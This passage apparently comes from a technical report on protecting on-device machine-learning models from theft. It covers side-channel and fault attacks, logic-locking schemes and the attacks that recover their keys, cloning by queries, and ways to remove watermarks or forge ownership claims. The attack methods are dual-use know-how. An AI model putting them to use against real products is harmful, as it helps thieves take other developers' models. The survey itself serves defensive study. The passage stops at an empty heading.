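Fault attacks push a processor outside its normal operating conditions so that it miscalculates, which can expose secrets or skip a security check. Oesch and colleagues cite two that broke TrustZone and SGX through the processor's own power-management controls, which software can reach. Although the attacks worked on particular older chips, they undermine the common assumption that breaking a TEE requires opening the device.

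Power analysis works because a chip draws slightly different amounts of power when it processes different numbers. An attacker measures many runs of the same calculation and averages them until the weights or keys can be distinguished from the noise. In *Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels*, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) surveyed such attacks on neural networks and tested their limits on a modern commercial chip. They found that the attacks depend heavily on the platform and on assumptions about what the attacker can do. A successful attack on one board is therefore weak evidence that the same attack would work on a given phone.

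The standard defence is masking, which splits each secret value into random parts. To protect a weight w, the chip picks a random number s and works separately with s and w − s, so that measuring either part alone reveals nothing about w. It has to keep the parts separate at every step, including ReLU and transfers to memory. Oesch and colleagues cite masked neural-network circuits whose chip area multiplied by running time is 4.7 to 5.4 times that of unmasked ones, as it would be for a circuit that is twice as large and takes two and a half times as long. Few phone makers would accept this for a camera effect, though it might make sense for a small model that protects payments.

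Shuffling the order of the calculations adds less overhead, but researchers have recovered the order from the same kind of measurements. Some embedded devices run models on programmable chips. The maker can encrypt the chip's circuit design, but that encryption doesn't cover weights the chip loads from separate memory.

The two-neuron trick could help against measurement, even though it fails against a copier with a public model. If the device chose a new P and D each time it started, an attacker could no longer average measurements from different sessions. Oesch and colleagues describe this use, which also appears in a 2024 patent application, and note its limits. Positive multipliers leave the sign of every weight unchanged, rounding can alter the answers of compressed models, and the exact identity does not hold for common alternatives to ReLU. An attacker can also take many measurements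 before the next restart. Oesch and colleagues leave open whether the trick would add anything to masking and shuffling.

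## Can training build the protection into the model?

Encryption, obfuscation and most partitioned designs hide a model after it has been trained. A developer can also train the model to resist theft. One aim is a locked model, which works badly for anyone who copies its file without the key. Another is a model that is hard to clone because its answers are of little use for training an imitation.

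In *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023) class access controls such as locks as preventive, whereas watermarks learned in training help an owner only after a theft. They note that someone who copies a locked model can easily detect the lock, because the model gives poor answers. A lock therefore has to withstand people who know it is there and can study the model file.

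### Locks inside the calculation

The simplest locks work much like encryption. *Deep-Lock* (2020) scrambles the weights with a secret key but leaves the architecture unchanged, and a wrong key produces random answers. *Turn Passive to Active* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a lighter method, which slightly alters only the few weights that most affect accuracy. With both methods, an authorised device must restore the true weights before using them, so an attacker can look for them in memory, as with any encrypted model.

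The Hardware Protected Neural Network, or HPNN, brings the key into training. Its inventors, Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, lock some of the neurons by giving each a secret bit K, which is 0 or 1. Before ReLU, a locked neuron calculates

z = (−1)ᴷ(Wx + b)

If a neuron's Wx + b is 3, ReLU passes on 3 when the key bit K is 0. When K is 1, the sign flips, so z becomes −3 and ReLU passes on 0. The weights adjust to these flips during training, so a device with the wrong key switches neurons on when they should be off. The vendor can publish the model file because only authorised chips hold the key. In the inventors' tests, accuracy fell by 73% to 80% without the key, and they reported that the protection resisted fine-tuning.

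In the equation, flipping z has the same effect as reversing the sign of the neuron's weights and bias. Someone who has the file is therefore missing only one sign for each locked neuron.

In 2024, Li, Zhao and colleagues turned this into an attack in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*. The attacker needs the file, an authorised device to query, and the model's full set of output scores, but no training data. The attacker doesn't have to guess all the signs at once, because each one affects the answers separately when its neuron is close to switching on or off. The attack works through the network layer by layer, checking each layer's signs before moving on. It recovered the exact key in all 12 tests. The table shows the longest key for each network, and the wrong-key figures are averages over 16 random keys.

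| Network and task | Key length | Accuracy, right key | Accuracy, wrong key | Queries to find the key | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, digits | 128 bits | 98.1% | 7.5% | 444 | 0.35 seconds |
| LeNet, digits | 128 bits | 99.0% | 16.4% | 1,464 | 10 seconds |
| ResNet18, ten kinds of object | 196 bits | 95.2% | 94.9% | 122,744 | 21 minutes |
| Vision Transformer, ten kinds of object | 196 bits | 98.9% | 98.0% | 95,808 | 112 minutes |

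On the two larger networks, the lock hardly worked. A copier with a random key lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, so had no reason to attack the lock. The two-layer network has only 320 hidden neurons, so 128 key bits affect 40% of them, while 196 bits affect a tiny share of the neurons in a network like ResNet18. Chakraborty and colleagues probably locked a larger share to get their much bigger drops in accuracy.

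The attack is convincing for small networks, but the effort it would take against a large network with an effective lock is unknown and could be considerable. When Li and colleagues lengthened the key on ResNet18 from 64 to 196 bits, the number of queries rose sevenfold. The attack also relies on ReLU's sharp switch between off and on, which the smoother functions in most language models lack, and the Vision Transformer they used was a version with ReLU. A device that returned only a label would probably hinder the attack too, because it depends on small changes in the scores.

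An attacker can easily make 123,000 queries to a phone model, though, because it runs on their own device, where nobody counts the queries. In *On the Difficulty of Hiding Keys in Neural Networks*, Pasquini (2020) had already extracted key bits from a different key-based network with limited effort.

### Where the key lives

HPNN assumes the device has secure storage for its key. *RBNN* (2021) argues that many cheap and mid-range phones lack it, and proposes deriving the key from the phone's ordinary memory chips instead. Tiny manufacturing differences affect the values memory cells take when the power comes on, so each device has its own pattern.

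With HPNN, the developer also has to know the key during training. Giving each phone a different key would mean training a separate model for each one, so a product line would probably share a key. A copier who recovered it from one phone could then unlock the model for everyone. *RBNN* combines a user's key with the device's pattern, so a leaked user key is useless on another phone.

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) proposes soft locks that let a model run on unauthorised hardware but make it much slower or less accurate there. It also describes stricter locks that tie a model to a device family, a product model or a single device, and that work without a secure chip. A soft lock may be enough against a competitor whose product needs good battery life, but it does little against a fraudster, who can wait a few extra seconds for each answer.

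### Passports and secret tokens

Passport layers use secret data as the key. Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, designed them for image models, whose layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across a picture. A passport layer then rescales and shifts each filter's result:

output = γ(W ∗ x) + β

γ = average(W ∗ P₁)

β = average(W ∗ P₂)

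The symbol ∗ stands for the sliding calculation. P₁ and P₂ are the passport, two arrays of numbers the owner makes by feeding chosen images through a similar network. A wrong passport produces the wrong γ and β. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy with the genuine passport was almost the same as for an ordinary model. With forged passports it fell to about 10%, no better than guessing.

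Fan and colleagues mainly wanted to settle disputes over who owns a model, and only one of their three versions requires the passport for the model to work. In that version the owner ships the passport with the model, which adds about 10% to the computation and leaves customers responsible for keeping the passport safe. In the other two, the owner keeps the passport and the shipped model works without it, so a stolen copy works too.

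Even the locking version can be bypassed. The weights and passport are fixed after training, so γ and β are too, and a copier who reads them from memory doesn't need the passport. A copier with only the file has to find two numbers per filter, which is much less work than retraining the model. For example, a layer with 256 inputs and 256 filters of 3 × 3 weights has nearly 590,000 weights but only 512 of these numbers. *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (2023) reports finding working substitute passports with less than 10% of the training data.

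Locks can also act on the input. Xue and colleagues describe a model that predicts well only when the input contains a secret token, which the authorised app adds before running the model. Another scheme they list requires each customer to enter a valid serial number. On a phone, the token passes through the app's memory each time the model runs, so anyone who can watch the app run can collect it. Li and colleagues consider input locks easy to remove because the key is not tied to the weights.

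### Models that fail on the wrong data

Non-transferable learning restricts a model to one kind of data. A model that has learned to read handwritten digits can usually read some printed or photographed ones as well, and a copier may want it for that. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, trained models to lose this ability. They call the data on which the model should work the source domain, and the data on which it should fail the auxiliary domain. In its basic form, training minimises

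L = L_S − min(β, αL_A)

L_S is the model's error on the source domain and L_A its error on the auxiliary domain. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls when the model does worse on the auxiliary data. β caps the subtracted term and is unrelated to the β in passport layers. Wang and colleagues set α to 0.1 and β to 1. If L_S is 0.2 and L_A is 5, the loss is 0.2 − 0.1 × 5 = −0.3. Once L_A reaches 10, raising it further no longer lowers the loss, so training can focus on reducing L_S.

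This basic loss might change only the last part of the network, which a copier could retrain with a few examples. The full version therefore multiplies L_A by a measure of how differently the network represents the two kinds of data internally:

L = L_S − min(β, αL_A · L_dis)

Raising L_dis pushes the two representations apart in the earlier layers too. If the developer doesn't know where a copier might use the model, a second network generates altered versions of the source data to serve as the auxiliary domain.

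Non-transferable training worked well on digits. An ordinary model trained on one set of handwritten digits was 98.9% accurate on that set and 86.4% accurate on digits scanned from envelopes. A model trained with the non-transferable method was 97.9% accurate on the first set and 14.5% accurate on the envelope digits.

But a competitor would usually want to use a stolen model on the same kind of data as the owner, and this training alone would not prevent that. Wang and colleagues therefore also made a version that requires a faint patch on each picture, which acts as a key.

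| Data the model was trained on | Accuracy with the patch | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.5% | 11.6% |
| Digits scanned from envelopes | 98.9% | 6.6% |
| House numbers in street photographs | 88.9% | 9.2% |
| Handwritten digits on varied backgrounds | 90.6% | 25.6% |
| Synthetic digits on complex backgrounds | 95.8% | 33.7% |

Wang and colleagues did not try to make the patch hard to forge. An app that adds the patch to each picture would expose it, just as it would expose a secret token.

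### Repairing a non-transferable model

Non-transferable models initially looked robust. After Wang and colleagues applied six methods for removing watermarks, including fine-tuning, the models still failed on the data they were supposed to fail on. Those methods were not designed to undo non-transferable training. In *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025) tested five non-transferable training methods against 15 attacks, giving each attacker 10% of the training data.

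The models in the table were trained on one of two collections of photographs and barred from the other. The table gives their accuracy on the forbidden collection. An ordinary model reaches 65.7%, and guessing gives about 10%. Each attack column shows the most successful attack of its kind.

| Training method | Before any attack | After training on allowed data | After training on labelled forbidden data | After training on unlabelled forbidden data |
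|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL (Wang and colleagues) | 9.9% | 44.3% | 37.8% | 52.8% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 61.0% | 15.9% | 63.8% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 42.1% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 60.1% | 72.9% | 56.7% |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 60.6% | 58.4% | 43.6% |

Plain fine-tuning on the allowed data recovered little except against SOPHON. The damaging attack in that column, TransNTL, exploits a side effect of the lock. The NTL and CUTI-domain models also made mistakes on slightly altered versions of the allowed data. The attacker trains the model to treat altered pictures as it treats the originals, which restores most of its ability on forbidden data without using any examples of that data.

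The last column shows that one method for adapting a model to new, unlabelled data raised the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' model from 9.9% to 52.8%, although they had expected such methods not to work on it. SOPHON is the only one of the five that trains against simulated fine-tuning, yet it was the weakest against real fine-tuning, after which its model was more accurate on the forbidden data than an ordinary model.

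The protection may also make the model less accurate for its owner. On DomainNet, a harder image dataset, an ordinary model scored 45.6% on the kind of data it was meant to handle. Accuracy fell to 7.6% with Wang and colleagues' method and to 0.8% with CUPI-domain, both too low for a vendor to ship.

A copier will compare a repaired model with the free alternatives. The model's 10% accuracy without the key therefore matters less than how good it becomes after a few hours of repair, compared with a public model after the same few hours. Hong and colleagues did not run that comparison, which would be the more useful test for apps that adapt public models, as it was for the scrambled weights in the previous section.

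### Cloning by queries

Protecting the model file doesn't stop someone from training an imitation on the model's answers. Researchers have studied this kind of cloning since 2016. According to the survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), most of the work concerned models that sort inputs into categories, predict a number, or learn to act in an environment.

The success of a cloning attack depends largely on which inputs the attacker sends to the model. Knockoff Nets, an influential method from 2019, used photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, to clone models that recognised bird species, indoor scenes and other objects. A later method, DFME, needs no photographs. It trains a second network to generate images for which the clone and the original give different outputs. DFME took 20 million queries to clone a model trained on CIFAR-10, several hundred times the number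 of images in that model's training set.

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) measured how much having the right inputs helps an imitator. The imitator received part of the original model's training data without labels and used the original model to label it. The experiments covered two models, one that classified CIFAR-10 photographs and a version of BERT that judged how two sentences related to each other.

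| Share of the original training data available to the imitator | Photograph model | Sentence model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| Accuracy of the original model | 95.54% | 83.64% |

Adding queries from other sources mainly helped imitators who had little data. It improved accuracy by up to 50% for those with 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, but by at most 1.4% for those with half of them.

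Other researchers try to recover the weights themselves from the model's answers. According to Li and colleagues, the leading method in 2024 needed more than two million queries to partly rebuild a network of under 1,000 neurons. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues extended this work to models that return only a label. For a sizeable model, training an imitation is still far easier than recovering the weights.

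### Does cloning save money?

Shafran and colleagues argue that researchers exaggerate the practical threat from cloning, because the imitator often bears much the same costs as the original developer. In their model, cloning pays only if

n_a(l_a + d_a) < n(l + d)

The owner labels n examples, paying l to label each one and d to collect it. The subscript a marks the imitator's figures. For CIFAR-10, labelling 60,000 pictures was estimated to cost $2,000 to $2,400, and collection was treated as free because anyone can gather such pictures online. A DFME imitator who makes 20 million queries must then pay less than $0.00012 per answer to save money. One who uses 3,000 suitable pictures can pay up to $0.80 per answer.

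The second figure is based on too few pictures for an imitator to make a good copy. Those 3,000 pictures are 5% of the data, and even 10% produced a copy that was 16 points less accurate than the original. At 50%, the copy's accuracy comes close to the original's, and the break-even price is $0.08 an answer.

Shafran and colleagues' other evidence is stronger. They trained some imitations on the original model's full probabilities, some on its labels alone, and some on the true labels that came with the data. With enough suitable data, all three kinds reached nearly the same accuracy, and in the case they describe in detail, all three learned at about the same speed. The original model's answers therefore helped no more than ordinary labels did. An imitator who already has suitable data saves only the cost of labelling it, and can often buy labels cheaply elsewhere. The researchers name medical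 data as an exception, because experts' labels are expensive.

The argument assumes an online service that charges for queries, and part of it fails when the model runs on the imitator's own phone, where each answer takes only time and electricity. The ten on-device models in the obfuscation tests described earlier averaged about 74 milliseconds per input. At that speed, 20 million queries would take one phone 17 days, or ten phones less than two days. The imitator would still have to pay for the heavy computing that DFME requires, but not the query fees that made it uneconomic.

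The rest of the argument applies well to phones. The developer who adapts a free face model for about $55,000 spends $9,000 of that on labels. Cloning a vendor's model would save only the $9,000, because the developer would still need the photographs, the engineer and the computing. If labels cost the top price in Sun and colleagues' estimate, the saving would rise to $630,000, so cloning saves the most when unlabelled examples are plentiful and each label takes skilled work. Tencent's gesture model, which marks 31 points on a hand, may be such a case, because photographs of hands are easy to find but slow to label.

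Models built on rare data, such as the prostate cancer and psychiatric models described earlier, are harder to clone than to copy, because cloning a model requires suitable inputs and copying its file does not.

Cloning also serves purposes that the cost argument leaves out. Shafran and colleagues count a clone as successful if it does the original's job nearly as well. But a fraudster who wants to fool a face check needs a clone that makes mistakes similar to the original's, and the smile detector experiment described earlier showed that a rough one can be enough.

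### Answers that teach less

The easiest defence is to return a label without its probabilities. Many apps could do this with no drawback, but it offers little protection against an imitator with suitable data. In Shafran and colleagues' tests, such an imitator learned almost as much from labels alone as from probabilities. Probabilities helped somewhat when the imitator's data was scarce and unlike the original model's training data.

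The same result weakens defences that train a model to output misleading probabilities. Such a model still ranks the right category first but spreads the remaining probability over the others in an unhelpful pattern. An imitator who suspects this can keep the label and discard the rest. Non-transferable training can also hinder an imitator, because the model gives misleading answers to unfamiliar inputs, including the invented ones that data-free methods rely on. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (2025) calls this an out-of-distribution trap and proposes a way for the imitator to escape it.

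Other defences change the model's answers rather than the model itself. Prediction Poisoning distorts the output probabilities, within a set limit, so that they push the training of a copy in the wrong direction. Adaptive Misinformation gives false answers to inputs that look unlike the model's normal ones, on the assumption that honest customers rarely send them.

Shafran and colleagues built their own version of that second idea to find out how much imitators depend on unfamiliar inputs. If the original model's confidence in an answer is above a threshold, the system returns that answer. Otherwise it returns a false one, and it gives similar inputs the same false answer so that repeating a question doesn't reveal the deception.

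A simple case shows why this makes cloning harder. If a model separates two categories with a single straight line through the origin, an imitator can find the line with two queries anywhere. If the model follows a different line on each side of the region that matters, an imitator who doesn't know where that region lies needs at least six queries, or at least ten with two more lines on each side.

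In the experiments, false answers lowered the accuracy of imitators with little data to what it would have been without the extra queries, or below. The effect was weaker for the sentence model when the queries were real sentences from Wikipedia, which resemble its normal inputs. Imitators with plenty of suitable data lost little, because they did not need the extra queries. Giving false answers to normal inputs as well would hurt customers. Even a defence that gives them only to unusual inputs will sometimes mislead an honest user whose photograph is unusual, which could be dangerous in a medical app.

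PRADA examines the series of queries that a customer sends and raises an alarm if the distances between them don't look like ordinary use. It therefore needs a reliable record of past queries, which a server can keep. On a phone, the attacker can delete the record, reinstall the app or divide the queries among several phones.

Prediction Poisoning and Adaptive Misinformation treat each query separately, so they could run on a device without a server. But they alter the model's answer after it has been produced, and someone who controls the phone's software can read the original answer first. To prevent that, the vendor has to keep at least the last part of the model and the altering step inside a TEE. The altering step also uses battery power.

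A TEE could also limit the number of queries, if it can keep a count that the phone's owner cannot reset. A limit would suit a bank's face check, which a customer uses a few times a day at most, but not a camera effect. At 30 frames a second, an ordinary user of the effect puts 25,000 pictures through the model in 14 minutes, half as many as there are in CIFAR-10's training set.

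## Can an owner prove that a copy is theirs?

Some copiers will get past every defence described so far, and the owner then has to show that a rival's model came from theirs. If the copier ships the file unchanged, the owner only has to compare the two files, because networks trained separately almost never end up with the same weights. Comparison is harder if the copier has fine-tuned, compressed or scrambled the model, or keeps it on a server where outsiders cannot read it.

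Comparing files can also mislead. Many models on phones are adapted from public ones, so models from two honest developers who started with the same public model will have similar weights and give similar answers. Watermarks and fingerprints are meant to distinguish a copy from a model that is only similar. An owner adds a watermark to the model, whereas a fingerprint is a trait the model already has.

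### A message in the weights

The earliest method, published by Uchida and colleagues in 2017, stores a message of zeros and ones in the weights of one layer. According to *How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), the owner reads the message by averaging the layer's filters into a single list of numbers w and multiplying it by A, a secret table of random numbers with one row for each bit. Each result of zero or more reads as 1, and each negative result reads as 0.

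To write the message, the owner adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Intellectual Property Protection*, give the general form, which for one bit b and its row a comes to

L = L₀ + λL_R

L_R = −[b log σ(a·w) + (1 − b) log(1 − σ(a·w))]

L₀ is the model's ordinary error, σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and λ sets how much the message counts. Suppose w is (0.4, −0.1) and the row is (1, 3). The result is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, which reads as 1 because it is positive. If the owner wants a 0, L_R changes the weights until the result is negative. Moving w to (0.38, −0.14) is enough, since 0.38 − 0.42 = −0.04. A real layer has far more weights, so training can set many signs at once while barely changing the model's answers.

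An unmarked model matches each bit about half the time, so the chance that it matches a 64-bit message by luck is about one in 18 billion billion. But this calculation holds only if the owner fixed A and the message beforehand. Multiplying a row of A by −1 flips the bit it reads, so anyone who already has a model's weights can choose an A that produces any message.

The owner also needs the suspect model's weights, which a thief can encrypt. If the copy is on a phone, the owner can try the extraction methods that copiers use, but can't extract the weights of a copy on a server.

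### Secret questions with chosen answers

A watermark can also be built into the model's behaviour, where the owner can check for it by querying the model. In a scheme that Adi and colleagues published in 2018, the owner collects abstract pictures, called triggers, that are unrelated to the model's task, assigns each a randomly chosen answer, and fine-tunes the model until it returns those answers.

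Suppose an owner has 20 triggers and the model sorts pictures into ten categories. An unrelated model should agree with a random answer about one time in ten, which makes two matches out of 20. The chance of ten or more is

P = Σ C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 10 to 20

which comes to about seven in a million. A vendor that checked 1,468 innocent apps with this rule would have about a 1% chance of accusing even one of them. Lukas and colleagues used a looser rule in their experiments, under which an unmarked model passes as a copy one time in 20. The same search would then produce about 73 false accusations.

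The one-in-ten figure needs checking against real models. Lukas and colleagues tried sets of 100 triggers on 30 unmarked image classifiers. Under their one-in-20 rule, the scheme by Adi and colleagues required 15.0% agreement, almost exactly what chance predicts. Another scheme uses slightly altered ordinary pictures and expects the correct answer. Unmarked models often give that answer anyway, so the threshold was higher, at 53%, and 72% on a larger image collection.

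The calculation also counts each trigger as independent evidence. If all 20 pictures carry the same white square and share one expected answer, a single quirk in a model that was not copied could produce all 20 matches.

It matters as much that the owner chose the triggers and their answers before querying the suspect model. Otherwise, an accuser could try 200 pictures with random answers, keep the 20 or so that happen to match, and present them as a perfect score. To rule this out, before any dispute the owner can register a timestamped code calculated from the triggers, the answers and the model. The code reveals nothing about the triggers, but it would no longer match if the owner changed them.

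### Fingerprints

A fingerprint requires no change to the model, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, and an owner can look for one after release. A typical fingerprint is a set of inputs close to the point where the model switches from one answer to another. In one method, the owner trains several copies and several unrelated models, then searches for altered pictures on which the copies agree with the original and the unrelated models do not. If the original was adapted from a public model, the unrelated models should include other adaptations of that public model.

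Language models make ownership harder to prove because they can word the same answer in many ways. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) proposes asking questions with a fixed set of answers. The owner records the protected model's normal answer, then searches for added text that makes the model give an unlikely answer chosen in advance. However, according to the paper, verifying that a deployed language model derives from a protected one is still an unsolved problem.

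*SEAL* (2025), which proposes a watermark for language models, argues that fingerprints cannot distinguish a stolen copy from a legitimate one. A watermark that is identical in every copy has the same limitation.

### Accusing an innocent developer

Registering the triggers early does not stop a dishonest accuser. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an accuser who registers triggers before the victim's model exists, knowing nothing about it. The accuser trains several models on similar data and alters ordinary pictures until all of the models make the same mistakes on them. Models that learn the same task tend to share weaknesses, so the victim's model will often make those mistakes too.

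The test used CIFAR-10 photographs and 100 triggers. The innocent model differed from the accuser's in architecture and training data. The strictest threshold in the table is the lowest score among real copies, and the middle one averages the scores of real copies and unrelated models.

| Scheme | Innocent model's matches | Middle threshold | Strictest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers to abstract pictures (Adi and colleagues) | 94.3% | 29.0% | 48.0% |
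| Triggers that share features with normal data | 69.3% | 32.9% | 64.0% |
| Triggers disguised as normal pictures | 94.3% | 61.5% | 100% |
| False answers planted in a customer's queries | 69.3% | 38.5% | 76.0% |
| Fingerprints | 94.3% | 57.5% | 87.0% |

All five false claims passed the middle threshold, which Liu and colleagues consider the most sensible in practice, and three also passed the strictest. A rate of 94.3% corresponds to about 19 matches out of 20, and the odds of that happening by luck are about two in a billion billion. The calculation rules out coincidence, but it doesn't rule out that someone designed the triggers to fool unrelated models.

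The attack also worked on Rekognition, Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, which matched 68% of the triggers, enough to pass even the strictest threshold for all five schemes. Making a set of triggers took 9 to 19 minutes, not counting the time to train the accuser's models. The attack worked even when the accuser's model had only 75% accuracy and the victim's had 86.3%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a judge train several unrelated models and reject any claim that would also identify them as copies. This seems the most practical remedy, though an accuser who can query the judge's models might design triggers that avoid matching them. The judge could also choose the triggers, but for a watermark that means involving the judge before every release. A developer who trained a model to resist altered pictures cut the false matches from 94.3% to 32.5%, but accuracy fell by 3.2 points.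 The false-match rate was still above the 29% middle threshold in the table's first row.

*FIT-Print* (2025) has since confirmed the problem by making false ownership claims succeed against three existing fingerprint methods. It proposes fingerprints aimed at a chosen target instead.

### Marking apps that are already in the store

Most watermarking methods require training the model, which many app developers cannot do and the usual phone formats do not support. Huang and colleagues designed *THEMIS* so that an app store could mark models after developers submit their apps. The store extracts the model, rebuilds it in a form that allows changes, calculates new weights for its last layer, and puts the marked model back in the app.

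The calculation needs no training. The last layer turns a table of inputs X into a table of scores Y = XW + b, with one score per category, and the highest score decides the answer. The store feeds in pictures that carry a small pattern, then swaps two scores for each. If the model scores a marked picture of a dress 6 for "dress" and 2 for "coat", the new scores are 2 and 6. Calling the changed table Y′, the store solves for new weights:

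W′ = X⁺(Y′ − b)

X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X, a standard tool for finding the closest fit when no exact answer exists.

The store doesn't have the developer's training data, so the evaluation covers three situations. In the first, the store has no examples and builds a substitute set from a public collection of AI-generated pictures. The table shows averages over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

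| Data the store has | Triggers that get the chosen answer | Average accuracy lost | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 8.1 points | 12.8 points |
| A tenth of the original amount | 91.8% | 4.3 points | 6.7 points |
| The full amount | 96.6% | 0.4 points | 0.9 points |

Huang and colleagues tested 100 marked and 100 unmarked models and set the threshold for recognising a copy at 40%. They then tried to mark 403 real apps from Google Play and succeeded with 327 (81%). They failed when an app resisted repackaging or when they could not decrypt its model.

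Success here meant that the app kept running and gave the planned answers to triggers. It did not cover how much accuracy the models lost. One of the apps was a skin-cancer detector with no usable example data, and the test models lost an average of eight points of accuracy in that situation. Few developers would accept that loss in a medical app, and a store that caused it would be responsible for the mistakes.

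In cloning tests, the imitations still gave the chosen answer to at least 82% of triggers, far above the threshold. The team did not test fine-tuning or pruning (deleting the least important weights), arguing that phone formats block them. That reasoning is weak, because *THEMIS* itself makes the models writable, and the conversion study described earlier made most phone models trainable again. The whole mark is in the last layer, which takes a copier the least computation to retrain.

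Having the store mark the models helps prevent false claims, since the store sets the triggers before any dispute and has no stake in the outcome. But a store that marks every model it receives will also mark a stolen model for the thief. Many of the models it marks would belong to neither party, because most of the models in this collection are probably Google's free ones.

### A mark that passes into a clone

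An imitation made by querying a model may never pick up the original's triggers. A scheme called DAWN addresses this by giving false answers to a few of each customer's queries and recording them as triggers, but it needs a server that sees the queries. *DynaMarks* (2022), by Chakraborty, Xing and colleagues, proposes a version for devices that keeps no record. Chakraborty also co-invented HPNN, the chip-based lock described earlier, and the paper concedes that such hardware cannot stop its own users from cloning the model.

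*DynaMarks* changes the probabilities that come with a model's answers. When the top category scores at least 0.9, the device moves a random amount between 0.01 and 0.19 from it to another category. If a picture scores 0.97 for "dog" and 0.01 for "cat", the device might report 0.85 and 0.13. The top category always keeps at least 0.71, so the answer stays the same and the model loses no accuracy. Secret settings determine which categories receive the extra probability more often.

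To check a suspect, the owner runs the same test pictures through the suspect, the original model and the altered version, then compares how their probabilities are distributed:

η = (distance from suspect to original) / (distance from suspect to altered version)

A value above 1 means that the suspect resembles the altered version more, which is what the owner expects of a clone.

| Suspect model | Clothing pictures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ten categories |
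|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, trained on half the data | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Clone from 100 averaged answers per picture | 2.52 | 2.56 | 1.80 |
| Clone with 10% of its connections removed | 2.61 | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Clone with a different architecture | 2.57 | 1.93 | 1.64 |

The gap between the first row and the others is clear, but the first row comes from only one unrelated model per dataset, and Chakraborty and colleagues chose the threshold of 1 after seeing the results. The alteration mostly makes a model's outputs less confident. An unrelated model that happened to be less confident than the original might also score above 1, and the experiments did not test such a model.

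Like the misleading probabilities described in the previous section, the mark probably fails against an imitator who keeps only the labels, because *DynaMarks* never changes the top answer. The owner also needs to see the suspect model's probabilities, which many apps don't show.

### How well marks survive removal

Watermark designers usually test their schemes against a few attacks they chose themselves. Lukas and colleagues instead ran the same large set of attacks against 11 schemes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They counted an attack as successful if it pushed the mark below the detection threshold and lowered the copied model's accuracy by at most five points.

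None of the 11 watermarking schemes tested survived every attack. Removing the marks lowered the copied model's accuracy by less than one point on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the loss was three points for the most resistant scheme and at most two for the rest. No single attack removed every mark, but combinations of attacks did. Reordering a network's neurons erased one of the marks, and a small shift of the filters followed by fine-tuning removed the one by Uchida and colleagues.

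Cloning was the most effective kind of attack overall. The least demanding version starts from a free model trained for something else and trains it on the marked model's answers. On CIFAR-10, this took about 5,000 unlabelled pictures, a tenth of the training set, and about 24 minutes, compared with an hour to train a model from scratch. On ImageNet, it took at least 500,000 pictures and about 25 hours of computing. Developers already adapt public models in much the same way, so a thief could remove a mark by accident.

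Newer marks hold up better against fine-tuning. *Cert-LAS* (2026) tested marks in image generators, with the threshold set so that only one unmarked model in a million would pass as a copy. An older mark disappeared after 400 steps of fine-tuning, while the new one was still detected more than 99% of the time after 2,000. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that its mark for robot-control models was detected close to 100% of the time after training on new tasks and after removing one of the robot's two camera views. For language models, *SAME* (2026) reports that every trigger still worked after separate fine-tuning on each of several tasks. *T2S* (2026) reports that cloning an already cloned model lowered the success of its triggers by at most 0.5%.

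The designers reported these results themselves, and most of the results concern changes that a customer might make without trying to remove anything. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten recent fingerprint schemes against someone who hosts a stolen language model and wants to hide it. After studying how each scheme worked, they defeated all ten completely and kept the models useful. A 100% survival rate under fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a fingerprint would survive a thief who knows how the scheme works.

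### Marks for language models on devices

*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that marks in a model's output are easy to find and remove when the copier has the model on their own device, and proposes marking the weights instead, without retraining. Compression can also remove a mark made of small changes to the weights, because it may round each weight to four or eight bits. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes EmMark, a method that marks embedded models after compression.

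*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) inserts the mark both before and after compression. The mark affects the numbers that pass between layers, so the owner can check each layer separately. The paper reports reading back 100% of the message from models with 1 to 15 billion weights, compressed to four or eight bits.

Their aim is to stop resellers from replacing a phone maker's model with an unauthorised one. Every so often the TEE picks a few layers at random and checks their marks, and it resets the device if one is wrong. If someone has tampered with t of M layers and the TEE checks k each time, the chance of escaping r checks is

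(C(M − t, k) / C(M, k))ʳ

If 4 of 32 layers have been altered and each check covers 4 layers, one check misses the change 57% of the time, but ten checks in a row all miss it 0.4% of the time. The scheme assumes a trustworthy operating system, so it doesn't protect against many of the attackers described in earlier sections. It also does nothing to stop someone who moves a copied model to another computer, where no TEE checks it.

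### A different mark in each copy

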